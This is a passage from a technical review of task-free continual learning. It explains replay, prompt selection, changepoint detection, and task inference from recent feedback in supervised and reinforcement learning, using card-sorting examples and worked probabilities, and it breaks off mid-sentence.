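Replay needs no boundary signals if the rule for storing examples doesn't depend on the task. One simple rule is to give every incoming example a random number and keep the examples with the highest numbers. At any point, the buffer is a random sample of the whole stream so far. Zhu and colleagues use this rule for a buffer in their system. But this rule leaves little space for rare tasks. A task that made up 1% of the stream would have about five examples in a buffer of 500.

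Koh and colleagues instead schedule how a learner transfers past knowledge, and use the data to set the balance between past and present in its training objective. They also devised a new measure of forgetting, because existing measures are hard to apply without task boundaries. Their tests included a periodic stream, since real data often repeat in cycles.

Recent comparisons show that replay still far outperforms ordinary training. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, report results for a blurred version of CIFAR-100, in which half of the classes appear in only one task and the rest are shared between tasks. Every method started from the same pretrained image network. Ordinary fine-tuning ended at 10.4% accuracy, while simple replay reached 60.7% with a buffer of 500 images and 71.8% with 2,000.

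But a network that starts with good features may not need a buffer. Park and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and reached 87.5% final accuracy without a buffer. Adding a buffer of 500 images lowered accuracy to 85.6%, while a buffer of 2,000 raised it to 88.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both buffers lowered final accuracy.

### Does prompt selection help?

The added parameters in that experiment are *prompts*, learned vectors that steer a pretrained network without changing its weights. Many recent methods keep a pool of prompts, each with a vector called a key. They compare an image's features with the keys, select the prompt with the closest key, then train that prompt and move its key closer to the features. Ideally, different prompts come to store knowledge about different kinds of input.

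Park and colleagues found little sign of this in three task-free methods. In two of them, the choice of prompt was almost unrelated to the image's class. The third separated the classes slightly better but rarely or never used some of its prompts. Even DualPrompt, which receives task labels during training, selected the right task's prompt less than half the time during testing.

They then compared three ways of choosing a prompt on the blurred CIFAR-100 stream:

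| Prompts per layer | Choice of prompt | Trainable parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Closest key | 560,000 | 82.12% |
| 10 | Random | 553,000 | 81.85% |
| 1 | None | 138,000 | 82.38% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, so learned selection gave no clear benefit over choosing prompts at random or using only one.

The improvement to 87.5% came mainly from two changes to the classifier. One stops the length of a class's weight vector from affecting its score, because classes learned early tend to have shorter vectors. The other excludes classes absent from the current batch, which is essentially the label trick. Without this second change, accuracy fell to 51.8%.

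This is good evidence that prompt selection is unnecessary on streams like these, where each image has one correct label throughout. It doesn't show that a learner can do without context when the correct label changes. In card sorting, a learner that used a single prompt, or chose prompts by the card's appearance, couldn't follow a change of rule.

### Estimating the time since the last change

Change detection lets a learner stop relying on outdated evidence. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents the classic Bayesian method. It keeps a probability for every possible *run length* r_t, the time since the last change, rather than deciding outright whether a change has happened.

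With each new observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability of a drop is the *hazard* H, which can be constant or depend on how long the run has lasted. The method updates the joint probability of the run length and the data as follows:

P(r_t, x_1:t) = Σ P(r_t | r_t−1) · P(x_t | r_t−1, x^(r)) · P(r_t−1, x_1:t−1).

The sum runs over all values of r_t−1. The first factor is H if the run length drops and 1 − H if it grows. The second is the probability of the new observation under a model fitted only to the data x^(r) from the current run. The third carries over from the previous step. Dividing by the total gives a *belief*, a probability distribution over run lengths.

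If a long run predicts the new observation badly, the long run becomes less probable and shorter runs become more probable. Adams and MacKay applied this method to 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where changes in the average reflect layers of rock. The estimated run length dropped near the jumps in the average. The number of possible run lengths grows with the stream, but discarding very improbable ones keeps the average amount of computation down.

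The method assumes that changes are abrupt and that the data before a change provide no information about the data after it. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means the detector can't recognise an old task when it returns.

### Passing the belief to a predictor

*Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma et al., 2019) combines this kind of detection with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. Its method, MOCA, keeps a version of the model for each possible run length. The version for run length 5, for example, has adapted only to the last five examples.

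At each step, MOCA does the following:

1. It receives an input x_t. If the model can estimate how likely that input is, MOCA updates its belief b_t(r) about the run length.
2. It predicts the label by averaging over the versions of the model, Σ_r b_t(r) p(y | x_t, η[r]), where η[r] is what the model has learned from the last r examples.
3. It receives the correct label and gives more weight to the run lengths that predicted it well.
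4. It adds the new example to each version, gives a run length of zero probability H, and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − H.

Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.7 to a long run under the colour rule and 0.3 to a new run in which all three rules are equally likely. The probability that the card with two red crosses belongs in the colour pile is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8. The learner can hedge this way without first deciding whether the rule has changed.

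Every step is differentiable, so Harrison and colleagues could train the predictor through the detector by gradient descent. The training stream must contain changes, but they need not be labeled. In one test, MOCA had to predict the height of a wave that occasionally changed without warning. After a change, the same input had a different correct output, and MOCA dropped the old data and fitted the new wave.

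MOCA still needs the correct label after each prediction. It also treats each task as new, so if the colour rule returns after a long absence, MOCA has to relearn it from new examples, though meta-learning should make this quick.

### Switching experts when the loss rises

TAME, the method from Zhu and colleagues, keeps its old skills in separate expert networks and uses the loss to switch between them during training. It smooths the active expert's loss by taking 20% of the new value and 80% of the previous average. If the result exceeds the mean of the last 100 values by more than three standard deviations, TAME switches to another expert whose loss is within that expert's normal range, or creates a new expert if there is none.

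When task 2 returned in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, TAME went back to the second expert instead of creating a new one. It scored 98.6% on split MNIST. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it scored 62.4%, compared with 20.5% for CN-DPM, though this comparison isn't quite fair because TAME used a pretrained network to choose the expert at test time.

That network, the selector, trains on a random sample of examples labelled with the expert that was active when they arrived. On CIFAR-100 it chose the right expert about 62% of the time, and about 79% when each task contained similar classes.

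TAME uses recent evidence to identify the task during training but only a single input at test time. In card sorting, the loss could show that the shape expert now fits better than the colour expert. The selector would receive only the card, so it could do no better than before. If correct answers kept arriving at test time, checking the loss would be a better way to choose the expert.

### Detecting changes in what an agent experiences

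Detecting change is harder in reinforcement learning because the data depend on the agent's policy as well as the task. An agent that gets better at a task visits different states and earns more reward, which can look like a change in the environment.

Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024) proposed SWOKS in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. The method represents each moment by the network's internal features, the action and the reward. It then measures the difference between recent and older batches of this data by quickly estimating how far the points in one batch would have to move to match the other. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers are likely to come from the same distribution, compares recent distances with earlier ones.

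If the test finds a change, SWOKS checks whether an old task has returned. The agent tries each old policy in turn and checks whether the resulting experience matches the stored data. It can't compare the new data with the stored data directly, because the two were collected under different policies. If nothing matches, SWOKS creates a new task label and a new policy. Dick and colleagues tested this on benchmarks that included small grid worlds and a simulated running robot, and describe the results as promising compared with related methods.

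### Detection with large pretrained models

Two methods from 2026 use large pretrained models to detect changes. These models stay fixed during training, so the detector's measurements don't shift as the learner improves.

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiUni, a method for language models. For each window of text, FiUni runs the original model forwards and backwards and finds the main directions in which the inputs and error gradients of selected layers vary. It then measures how much these directions overlap with those from earlier phases of the stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the overlap is at least 0.85, FiUni keeps training the matching set of added parameters. If it is between 0.65 and 0.85, FiUni expands that set, and if it is below 0.65, FiUni creates a new one.

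The phases that FiUni detected did not always match the datasets. It reused the same parameters when the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, and expanded the existing set when the stream moved between two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is sensible if the aim is to share skills, and Han and colleagues argue that it avoids creating unnecessary parameters.

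On a stream of 15 tasks, a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters trained with FiUni ended with an average accuracy of 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for the best of the compared methods that use task boundaries. On TRACE, a more varied set of tasks that includes code and mathematics, FiUni scored 55.2%, and no other method exceeded 34.2%. With the smaller T5-Large, FiUni scored 68.3% on the 15 tasks, below the 70.0% of a method that uses boundaries, perhaps because the smaller model had less room for new parameters. FiUni adds all its learned updates to the model at once, so the model still has to identify the task from the text of each question.

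Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, use a frozen image network to compare each batch with a store of recent images. Let C_t be the similarity, m_t its recent median and d_t its typical deviation from that median. LargeMonitor keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_t−1 + (m_t − C_t) − κ d_t).

Small dips in similarity cancel out, while a lasting fall adds up until the total reaches an alarm threshold. A multimodal model then uses some of the images to classify the cause as new classes, a change of visual style, corrupted images or a false alarm.

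The detector had a modest effect on learning. Yuan and colleagues added it to MVP, one of the prompt methods, so that MVP temporarily changed how much it trained on each batch after an alarm. On the blurred CIFAR-100 stream without replay, average accuracy over the stream rose from 68.2% to 69.9%, but final accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.1%. With a buffer of 2,000 images, average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.0% and final accuracy barely changed.

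### False alarms and delay

Every detector has to balance false alarms against delay. Suppose a card-sorting examiner gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, and the participant hears "wrong" after sorting a card on which all three rules disagree. If the rule changes before 10% of cards, the probability that it has just changed is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%.

If the rule changes before only 1% of cards, the same "wrong" implies a 16% probability that it has changed, and a second "wrong" in a row raises that to about 79%. A participant who reacts only when a change is more likely than not should therefore react at once in the first case and wait for a second error in the other.

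A detector with the wrong hazard will react too early or too late. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) therefore treats the hazard as a sensitivity setting, with a higher hazard making detection more sensitive.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. SWOKS uses a significance level of 0.001, but 1,000 independent tests at that level would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual correction divides the level by the number of tests, which isn't possible when the stream has no end. Dick and colleagues instead increase the older distances by 10% before each comparison, so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. They also switch detection off for the first 50,000 steps of a new task, while the policy is changing fastest, so a real change during that time would go unnoticed.

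Other methods get fewer false alarms by waiting for more evidence. FiUni requires two consecutive windows to agree before it reuses old parameters or creates new ones. TAME's smoothing limits the effect of a single bad batch, but if the threshold stayed fixed, a jump of five standard deviations in the loss would take five batches to cross it. LargeMonitor's alarm threshold involves the same trade-off. On a blurred Tiny ImageNet stream, all four image networks that Yuan and colleagues tried had error scores of at least 130 at the lowest threshold, 0 or 1 at a middle one, and 5 to 8 at the highest.

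Whether a false alarm or a late one is worse depends on what the learner does after an alarm. A false alarm may only waste memory on an unneeded expert, while a late alarm lets data from the new task overwrite an old skill. SWOKS includes a rollback procedure for late alarms, which is meant to ensure that each policy learns only from its own task.

### Gradual drift

Gradual change is hard to detect because each step looks like ordinary variation, and because many detectors compare the present with a recent past that has also drifted. For example, if the loss rises steadily by less than about a quarter of its usual standard deviation per batch, it raises the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 losses enough to keep TAME's threshold above it. Chance fluctuations could still trigger an alarm, but the rise itself would not, however high the loss became.

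In practice, the loss might hardly rise, because the active expert keeps learning. It would slowly turn into an expert on the new task and forget the old one.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar difficulty on CORe50, where the objects stay the same while their surroundings gradually change. Only their largest image network, with about 6.7 billion parameters, detected the changes without error, while the smaller ones detected them late or missed some. A larger store of recent images helps with noise, but too large a store smooths out the transition.

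Bayesian Gradient Descent avoids this problem because it does not need to detect task changes. Continuous protection is therefore better suited to streams that change gradually, provided that one set of weights can work for both the old and new tasks.

### Changes that leave the inputs untouched

A detector can't respond to a change that doesn't affect what it measures. LargeMonitor, for example, detects changes from images alone, so if the correct labels for cats and dogs were swapped while the images stayed the same, its similarity scores wouldn't change.

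FiUni could respond to such a change because error gradients depend on the correct answer. But its similarity score averages the overlap between inputs and the overlap between gradients, and it creates new parameters only when that score falls below 0.65. If the input overlap stayed at 1, the gradient overlap would have to fall below 0.3 for this to happen.

MOCA and TAME are better suited to this case, because a new rule makes their old predictions wrong. But they need feedback that distinguishes between the rules. For a quarter of the 64 cards, sorting by colour and sorting by number lead to the same pile, so feedback on those cards can't reveal a change from one rule to the other.

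Dick and colleagues point out that an agent's observations under a random policy can't reveal a change in the reward function, so SWOKS includes rewards in its comparison. The agent will still miss the change if the reward changes somewhere it no longer goes, because its experience will stay the same until it goes back to check.

### What to do after an alarm

When a card-sorting participant correctly concludes that the colour rule no longer applies, the new rule could be shape or number. A signal that indicates only that the rule has changed is the same in both cases, so it can't help the participant choose between them.

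Protecting both skills saves the participant from relearning them, but it doesn't help the participant choose between them either. LargeMonitor's diagnosis gives more detail about what has changed, but the participant can't tell from "new classes" or "a new visual style" what now counts as success.

TAME and SWOKS also check which old expert or policy fits the new experience. TAME accepts the first expert whose loss is within its normal range, even if another would fit better, and SWOKS has to try its policies one at a time. A learner could instead compare all the rules it knows against the last few cards and verdicts, and keep a probability for each rule.

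## Inferring the task from recent examples

A card sorter who keeps a probability for every rule has to revise those probabilities after each verdict. The revision has two steps. First, the learner allows for the chance that the task has changed since the last observation:

b⁻_t(c) = Σ_c' p(c|c') b_t−1(c').

Here b_t−1(c') is the belief in task c' after the last observation, and p(c|c') is the probability that task c follows task c'. Second, the learner multiplies by the likelihood of the new evidence, which is the probability that each task gives to the answer y_t for the input x_t:

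b_t(c) ∝ p(y_t|x_t, c) · b⁻_t(c).

The symbol ∝ means that the learner then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

MOCA applies a similar update to its belief about the time since the last change. If a model instead keeps a belief about the task itself, an old task can become probable again without relearning.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two tasks, A and B, with a 1% chance of a switch at each step. At each step the learner receives one piece of feedback, which points to the current task 80% of the time. Let b be the probability the learner assigns to B while A is active.

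The first step of the update gives b⁻ = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b). The second step divides the odds of B by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the feedback favours A and multiplies them by 4 if it favours B.

If the feedback keeps favouring A, b settles near 0.3%. It can't fall to zero, because the first step keeps adding almost one percentage point. Now suppose that B takes over and the next three observations all favour it:

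1. Allowing for a switch raises b from 0.3% to 1.3%, and the evidence raises it to 5%.
2. Allowing for a switch raises b to 6%, and the evidence raises it to 20%.
3. Allowing for a switch raises b to 21%, and the evidence raises it to 51%.

A fourth observation favouring B would raise the learner's belief in B to 81%. But 20% of the feedback after the switch still points to the wrong task, so the first three observations all favour B only about half the time. When they don't, the learner takes longer to identify B as the current task.

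### Speed against stability

How the learner responds to contradictory feedback depends on its assumed switch rate and feedback reliability. The table shows the probability it assigns to the other task after a long run of consistent feedback, and then after a run of contradictory observations.

| Chance of a switch | Feedback correct | Before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
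| 0.1% | 80% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.3% | 5% | 20% | 51% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 4% | 37% | 72% | 89% | 2 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.06% | 17% | 80% | 99% | 2 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 8 |

A learner tuned for frequent task switches infers a new task after two contradictions. But if the feedback is wrong 20% of the time, any two consecutive pieces have a 4% chance of both being misleading, so this learner will often switch when the task hasn't changed. Five in a row are misleading only 0.03% of the time, so a learner that waits for five makes few such mistakes but reacts slowly to a real change. More reliable feedback reduces both the false switches and the delay. When it is right 95% of the time, two contradictions are enough, because two consecutive pieces are both misleading only 0.25% of the time.

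*Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* writes the first step in terms of L, the logarithm of the odds between two states:

ψ = L + log((1 − H)/H + e^(−L)) − log((1 − H)/H + e^L).

H is the chance of a switch, and ψ is the belief before the new evidence arrives. As H approaches 0, ψ approaches L, so the learner keeps all its old evidence. When H is 0.5, ψ is 0 whatever the value of L, so the learner should ignore the past and use only the latest observation. When H is between 0 and 0.5, old evidence counts for less as time passes, and ψ can never exceed log((1 − H)/H). In the worked example, the learner therefore can't be more than 99% sure of the next task, however strong its past evidence.

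People seem to make roughly this calculation. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* reports on 48 people who had to judge a hidden state from the positions of stars. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, they treated the weak evidence as a sign of stability if they thought switches were rare and of change if they thought switches were common. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, 77% of participants did better than an idealised learner that never discounts old evidence, and 88% did better than one that uses only the last observation. Since the idealised learners applied their rules without error, the participants must have gained by discounting old evidence gradually.

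### One module for what, another for how

The worked example assumed that the learner already knew the probability of each answer under each task. In continual learning, the learner also has to learn the tasks from the stream.

He and colleagues divide this problem between two modules in their What & How framework. The What module takes the last k inputs, with their correct answers, and produces a representation c_t of the current task. The How module turns c_t into a predictor for new inputs. The prediction depends on c_t as well as the input, so the same input can get different answers at different times. They argue that using the most recent examples makes sense if the context stays fixed for a while or changes smoothly.

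The What module can be a network that encodes the examples, but He and colleagues used gradient descent instead. In their method MetaCoG, every weight θ_i has a mask value m_i, and the network uses the product θ_i σ(m_i), where σ converts the mask value into a number between 0 and 1. Each new batch goes through four steps:

1. MetaCoG sets all the mask values to 0, which puts every weight at half strength.
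2. It takes the previous batch, whose correct answers have now arrived, and adjusts the masks by a few steps of gradient descent to reduce the error on that batch. The weights θ stay fixed.
3. It uses the masked network to predict the answers for the current batch.
4. When the correct answers arrive, it updates θ to reduce the error of those predictions.

The last step trains the weights so that a few changes to the masks are enough to switch the network from one task to another. He and colleagues update the weights with Bayesian Gradient Descent, which here protects what the tasks share, while the masks represent how the tasks differ. The masks didn't necessarily end up at 0 or 1, so they scaled the weights rather than selecting a separate subnetwork for each task.

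A second method, MetaELLA, builds the network's weights by mixing ten stored sets of parameters, in proportions set by the task representation, a code of ten numbers. A third, MetaBGD, adjusts all of the weights instead of using a separate code. It begins from a starting point trained for fast adaptation, following model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

All three methods start from the same initial values for every batch, so they don't carry over what earlier batches revealed about the task. In terms of the belief update, they behave as though H were 0.5. This makes little difference when each batch contains 128 correctly labelled examples, as every batch did in two of the three experiments. It would matter more if the feedback were sparse or noisy.

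### Sine curves, permuted labels and alphabets

He and colleagues compared their three methods with Bayesian Gradient Descent alone and with Adam, a standard training algorithm. After the learner had trained on the whole sequence, they tested it on every task, first giving it a labelled batch from that task. All the methods could take five gradient steps on this batch, so any advantage had to come from how well earlier training had prepared the network to use it.

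In the first experiment, the tasks were ten sine curves with random heights and phases. A small network saw each curve for 1,000 batches and had to predict its value at a given point. At the end of training, every method could fit the last curve almost perfectly. When they received examples from the third curve, the methods with task inference quickly recovered it, while Adam and Bayesian Gradient Descent could not.

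The second experiment used MNIST, but permuted the labels instead of the pixels. A handwritten 7 might have the label 3 in one task and 9 in another, so the image contained no information about which of the five tasks was current. All the learners did well on the last task. On the earlier tasks, Adam and Bayesian Gradient Descent had chance-level accuracy, about 10% with ten classes. The methods with task inference could recall each task within five updates.

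He and colleagues then presented the tasks again, for ten batches each. At each switch, accuracy dropped for one batch, because the context still came from the previous task. One batch later, the methods with task inference were almost perfect again, while the other two had to relearn each task from scratch.

This is strong evidence that a network can keep conflicting skills and use recent examples to choose between them. But a batch of 128 random digits almost certainly includes all ten classes, so it reveals the complete new labelling. A learner that recognised the digits could work out the labels even for a permutation it had never seen. It would need far fewer examples to choose among five permutations it already knew. If the permutations are random, one labelled image has about a 66% chance of ruling out the other four, and two labelled images of different digits have about a 96% chance.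 The experiment does not show whether the methods could identify a task from so few examples.

The third experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network learned 20 characters from each of ten alphabets, one alphabet at a time, and had a single set of 200 outputs. Alphabets look different, so the image gives evidence of the task, but Bayesian Gradient Descent alone still scored 0% on every alphabet except the last. With task inference, the results were comparable to those of a network that had a separate output layer for each alphabet and was told which one to use. Part of this gain may come from the labelled context batch, which also shows which 20 of the 200 outputs are in use.

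### Fast adaptation when tasks return

He et al. tested recall mainly after training was over. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (2020) proposes a test called OSAKA that measures how well a learner performs throughout the stream. The learner first trains on one set of tasks, then enters a stream in which old tasks return and unfamiliar ones appear. It isn't told when the task changes. At each step, the task stays the same with probability α and otherwise changes to another at random. The score is the average accuracy of all the predictions, each made before the correct answer arrives.

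The paper also introduces Continual-MAML, which keeps two sets of weights. The slow weights store general knowledge and serve as a starting point. The fast weights begin as a copy of the slow ones and adapt to the current task. At each step:

1. Continual-MAML predicts the answers with its current fast weights.
2. When the correct answers arrive, it adapts a fresh copy of the slow weights to them and compares the two sets of predictions.
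3. If the current fast weights are not much worse, it assumes that the task is the same and continues to train them.
4. If they are much worse, it assumes that the task has changed. It uses the data from the old task to improve the slow weights, and then starts new fast weights.

The first prediction after a switch will usually be wrong because the fast weights still suit the old task, and this limits the score. In a test with four classes, a model that guessed randomly at each switch and was right everywhere else would score 98.5% when α is 0.98 and 92.5% when it is 0.90.

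One set of experiments used images of characters in different fonts. Most tasks were to identify which of four characters an image showed, but some were to identify which of four fonts the character was in. These font tasks used characters from the familiar alphabet, so the inputs stayed the same and only the correct answers changed.

| Method | All tasks, α = 0.98 | Fonts, α = 0.98 | All tasks, α = 0.90 | Fonts, α = 0.90 |
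|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no earlier training | 59.6% | 50.7% | 27.5% | 26.9% |
| Bayesian Gradient Descent | 68.3% | 56.1% | 33.9% | 30.3% |
| MAML | 71.2% | 37.9% | 69.3% | 40.4% |
| Continual-MAML | 86.3% | 72.0% | 76.3% | 58.5% |

Tasks last 50 steps on average when α is 0.98 and 10 steps when it is 0.90. With the shorter tasks, Adam's accuracy fell almost to the chance level of 25%, because it could not learn a task before the next one began. MAML adapted quickly at either pace but did poorly on fonts, because it had trained only on recognising characters and never updated its starting weights.

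Detecting changes helped most when tasks lasted longer. With α at 0.98, training the same fast weights until a change was detected raised Continual-MAML's total accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%. On Tiered-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the same feature lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 53.4% when α was 0.90, although the results varied a lot between runs. MAML did best there, with 60.4%.

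Continual-MAML's fast weights represent only the current task, and it doesn't keep a list of tasks or an estimate of which one is active. When an old task returns, Continual-MAML has to adapt to it again from the slow weights. This works in OSAKA because every batch of answers contains enough information for fast adaptation. OSAKA also draws the next task at random from the others, so the switches have no pattern for a learner to exploit.

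### Searching for the task instead of relearning it

A learner can avoid some of this relearning if it first checks whether it already has the right skill. The algorithm in *Thalamus* does this with a short vector z that controls how strongly the units of a network respond. It learns its first task by changing the weights. If accuracy then drops more than 0.1 below its running average, the algorithm freezes the weights and searches for a better z by gradient descent. If accuracy recovers, the network already had the skill. If not, the algorithm treats the task as new and goes back to changing the weights, starting from the z it reached.

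On an unlabelled stream of five tasks from neuroscience experiments, this algorithm averaged 3.6 weight updates, compared with 23.7 for a network that only changed its weights. Average accuracy was also higher, at 96% compared with 91%. However, including the changes to z during the search, the algorithm made about 272 updates on average, more than eleven times as many as the ordinary network.

The search works best when the model is making errors. When the algorithm updated both the weights and z on every trial, the two updates interfered with each other, and changes to z lowered accuracy on average.

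A version of split MNIST tests the search on conflicting objectives. The first three tasks each use a different pair of digits, labelled 0 and 1. The fourth and fifth reuse the images from the first two with the labels swapped. A learner that sees only the image can score 100% on the third task but can average at most 50% across the other four, so its maximum overall score is 60%. *Thalamus* reports around 59% for methods that infer the context from the image. The algorithm scored 96% with a labelled batch to guide its search.

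Gradient descent on z can take many steps, but Hummos, del Río and colleagues (2024) show in *Gradient-based inference of abstract task representations for generalization in neural networks* that one step can be enough. They start with a code that gives every task equal weight and measure, for each task, how the prediction error would change if that task had slightly more weight. They then convert these gradients into probabilities, which the learner can use in the belief update as a rough substitute for the likelihood p(y|x, c).

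Hummos and colleagues use the example of a stream of numbers drawn from around 0.2 or around 0.8, with occasional switches between the two. The gradients behaved much like the true likelihoods, and the Bayesian update worked normally when it used them instead. In another test, the hidden variable was the class of an image. Testing each candidate class separately took ten runs of the network and gave 91.9% accuracy, while a single gradient step took one run and gave 85.5%. The method reduces the computation needed for inference, but it doesn't show how a learner would discover the tasks, because the researchers supplied the task labels during training.

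### How separate skills can emerge

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, show how a network can discover tasks without an explicit rule for when to search. Their network adds up the outputs of several pathways:

y = Σ_p c_p W_p x.

Each pathway has a matrix of weights W_p and a gate c_p that controls its influence. Gradient descent trains both, but the gates change faster, and a penalty keeps them positive and limits their total size. For two tasks, the training reduces to a pair of equations:

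τ_w dw_p/dt = c_p (y\* − y)

τ_c dc_p/dt = w_p · (y\* − y) − (the penalty's effect).

Here w_p summarises what pathway p has learned, y\* is the correct response, and y\* − y is the remaining error. The constants τ_w and τ_c set the speed of change, with smaller values making it faster.

In the first equation, the error changes a pathway's weights only in proportion to its gate, so a nearly closed gate protects what the pathway has learned. In the second, a gate opens when its pathway would reduce the error, and opens faster when that pathway has learned the current task well. Each effect strengthens the other. In early blocks, the network relearned each task by changing the weights. Later, each pathway specialised in one task, and the network switched tasks mainly by changing the gates. When Sandbrink and colleagues removed the limits on the gates and the difference in speed between gates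 and weights, the network kept overwriting its old knowledge.

The network switched between tasks faster with practice and when each task lasted longer. It needs temporal correlation, which most methods treat as a problem, because a long block on one task gives a pathway time to specialise. The analysis mainly covers simple linear tasks, with only a small test on images of digits, so it explains how specialisation can arise but provides less evidence that it would arise in large networks.

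Language models can also learn to infer contexts without a special set of gates. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) fine-tuned several models to predict sequences from a task with hidden contexts. Before this training, the models inferred the context in 16.2% of sessions, rather than relying on the link between each stimulus and its response. Afterwards, they did so in 76.1%. When the context switches, a learner that has inferred the new context from one stimulus can immediately change its response to the others, whereas one that learned each link separately has to wait for feedback on each stimulus.

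### Inferring which step of a task comes next

A task can contain several steps that need different computations. In one memory task, for example, the learner waits, sees a direction, remembers it and then responds towards it. Another task has the same first three steps but requires a response in the opposite direction.

*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) applies the division into "what" and "how" to these steps. The "what" system is a probabilistic model that learns which steps exist, what the inputs and correct responses look like in each, and the order of the steps in each task. It maintains a belief p_t(z) about the current step z. The "how" system is a recurrent network, which carries information forward in time. It has a separate set of weights for each step, and at each moment it uses the average of these sets,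 weighted by the belief.

This structure lets the learner build a new task from familiar steps. After three related tasks, the learner had to learn a fourth that combined their steps in a new order. Shan and colleagues froze the "how" system and trained only the model of the steps. The learner reached about 83% accuracy after about 40 trials. Three other methods trained their full networks for 512 trials and reached 53% to 64%.

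But this system isn't task-free, because it receives the task label both in training and at test time. During the response step, the inputs are the same whether the correct direction is towards or away from the remembered one, and at test time the system isn't given the correct response. It uses the label and the usual order of steps to distinguish the two cases. Without the label, it would need other evidence of the current task.

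The model also treats two steps as one if they produce the same inputs and correct responses, as it did with waiting and remembering. Shan and colleagues suggest that errors in the how system could help reveal these hidden differences.

### Trying each stored task

When the number of known tasks is small, a learner can simply try them all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Experience Replay for Continual Visual Control and Forecasting*, do this with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The network takes a task label as an input, and during training it receives the correct one. When it has to continue a video without a label, it works as follows:

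1. It splits the frames it has seen into a first and a second half.
2. For each stored label, it predicts the second half from the first.
3. It chooses the label whose prediction has the smallest squared error.
4. It uses that label to predict the frames that come next.

This needs no human feedback, because the second half of the video shows whether the predictions were right. It also avoids training a separate task classifier, which could itself forget.

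Zhang and colleagues tested the method on videos of six human actions, such as boxing, walking and running. They measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. The score was 27.82 decibels with the inferred label and 26.56 with a random label, so the inferred label gave roughly a quarter less squared error. A simpler model without a task label scored 27.21, so a random label gave worse results than no label. When the network received a boxing video with the label for running, it produced a figure that moved its arms like a boxer and its legs like a runner.

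The amount of computation grows with the number of tasks, since each label needs its own prediction. The method can also tell tasks apart only if their labels lead to different predictions about what the learner will see. The kitchen robot's plates move in the same way whether it should put them away or lay the table, so a model that predicts only video would predict equally well with either label. It would also have to predict the reward or the correct action. Zhang and colleagues trained world models to predict rewards for simulated robots, but in those experiments they supplied the task label.

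### When the feedback comes too late

Except for Shan and colleagues' system, which has a label, these methods need evidence from the current task before they can use the right skill. In most of the experiments, that evidence was the correct answer to the previous batch.

Inference also requires each task to last longer than the evidence takes to arrive. A learner that infers the task from the previous batch relies on evidence from the wrong task for one prediction in ten if each task lasts ten batches, and for every prediction if the task changes with every batch.

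Delay has a similar effect. Suppose that feedback in the two-task example is perfect but arrives d steps late. The probability that the task is the same as it was d steps ago is

½(1 + (1 − 2H)^d).

If the task has a 1% chance of switching at each step, a ten-step delay in feedback limits the learner's confidence to 91%, and a 100-step delay limits it to 57%, little better than guessing. With a 10% chance of switching, a ten-step delay limits it to 55%. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* acknowledges that feedback may be delayed in real applications, but its experiments provide it after every prediction.

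In the experiments that required the learner to infer the task, the learner did not control what it observed. The order of the data did not depend on its predictions, and it was shown the correct answer whether its prediction was right or wrong. A card sorter, by contrast, is told only whether the chosen pile is right, so the choice of pile affects how much the sorter learns about the rule.

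## Agents that infer the task from their own experience

A card sorter learns less from being told whether one pile is correct than from being told which pile is correct. A card with two red crosses matches a different pile under each of the three rules, so seeing the correct pile would identify the rule. If the rules are equally likely, a sorter who tries one of these piles identifies the rule only a third of the time. On average, the feedback provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the rule.

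An agent in a Markov decision process faces this problem at every step. It takes action a_t in state s_t and sees only the reward and the next state that follow from that action. Its belief about the hidden context then becomes

b_t(c) ∝ p(r_t, s_t+1 | s_t, a_t, c) · b⁻_t(c).

The probability that the agent would choose a_t doesn't appear in this formula because the agent chose without access to c, so that probability is the same in every context and cancels out. The choice still matters because it determines which outcome the agent observes. If all the contexts that remain possible predict the same reward and next state for a_t, the belief doesn't change.

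Most of the agents in this section learn to earn reward without calculating such a belief, and they pick up information about the task only if it helps them earn more. They also differ in how much information their designers gave them.

### A recurrent agent with replay

3RL, short for replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning, is the agent that Caccia and colleagues built to replay whole trajectories. It combines three standard parts.

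The first is a recurrent network that takes the last h states, actions and rewards and condenses them into a short vector z_t. In the robot experiments, h was 15 steps and z_t had 30 numbers. The network is trained to make the other parts work better, not to identify the task.

The second part is soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a critic Q(s, a, z), which estimates future reward, and an actor π(a|s, z), which chooses actions. The critic's target is

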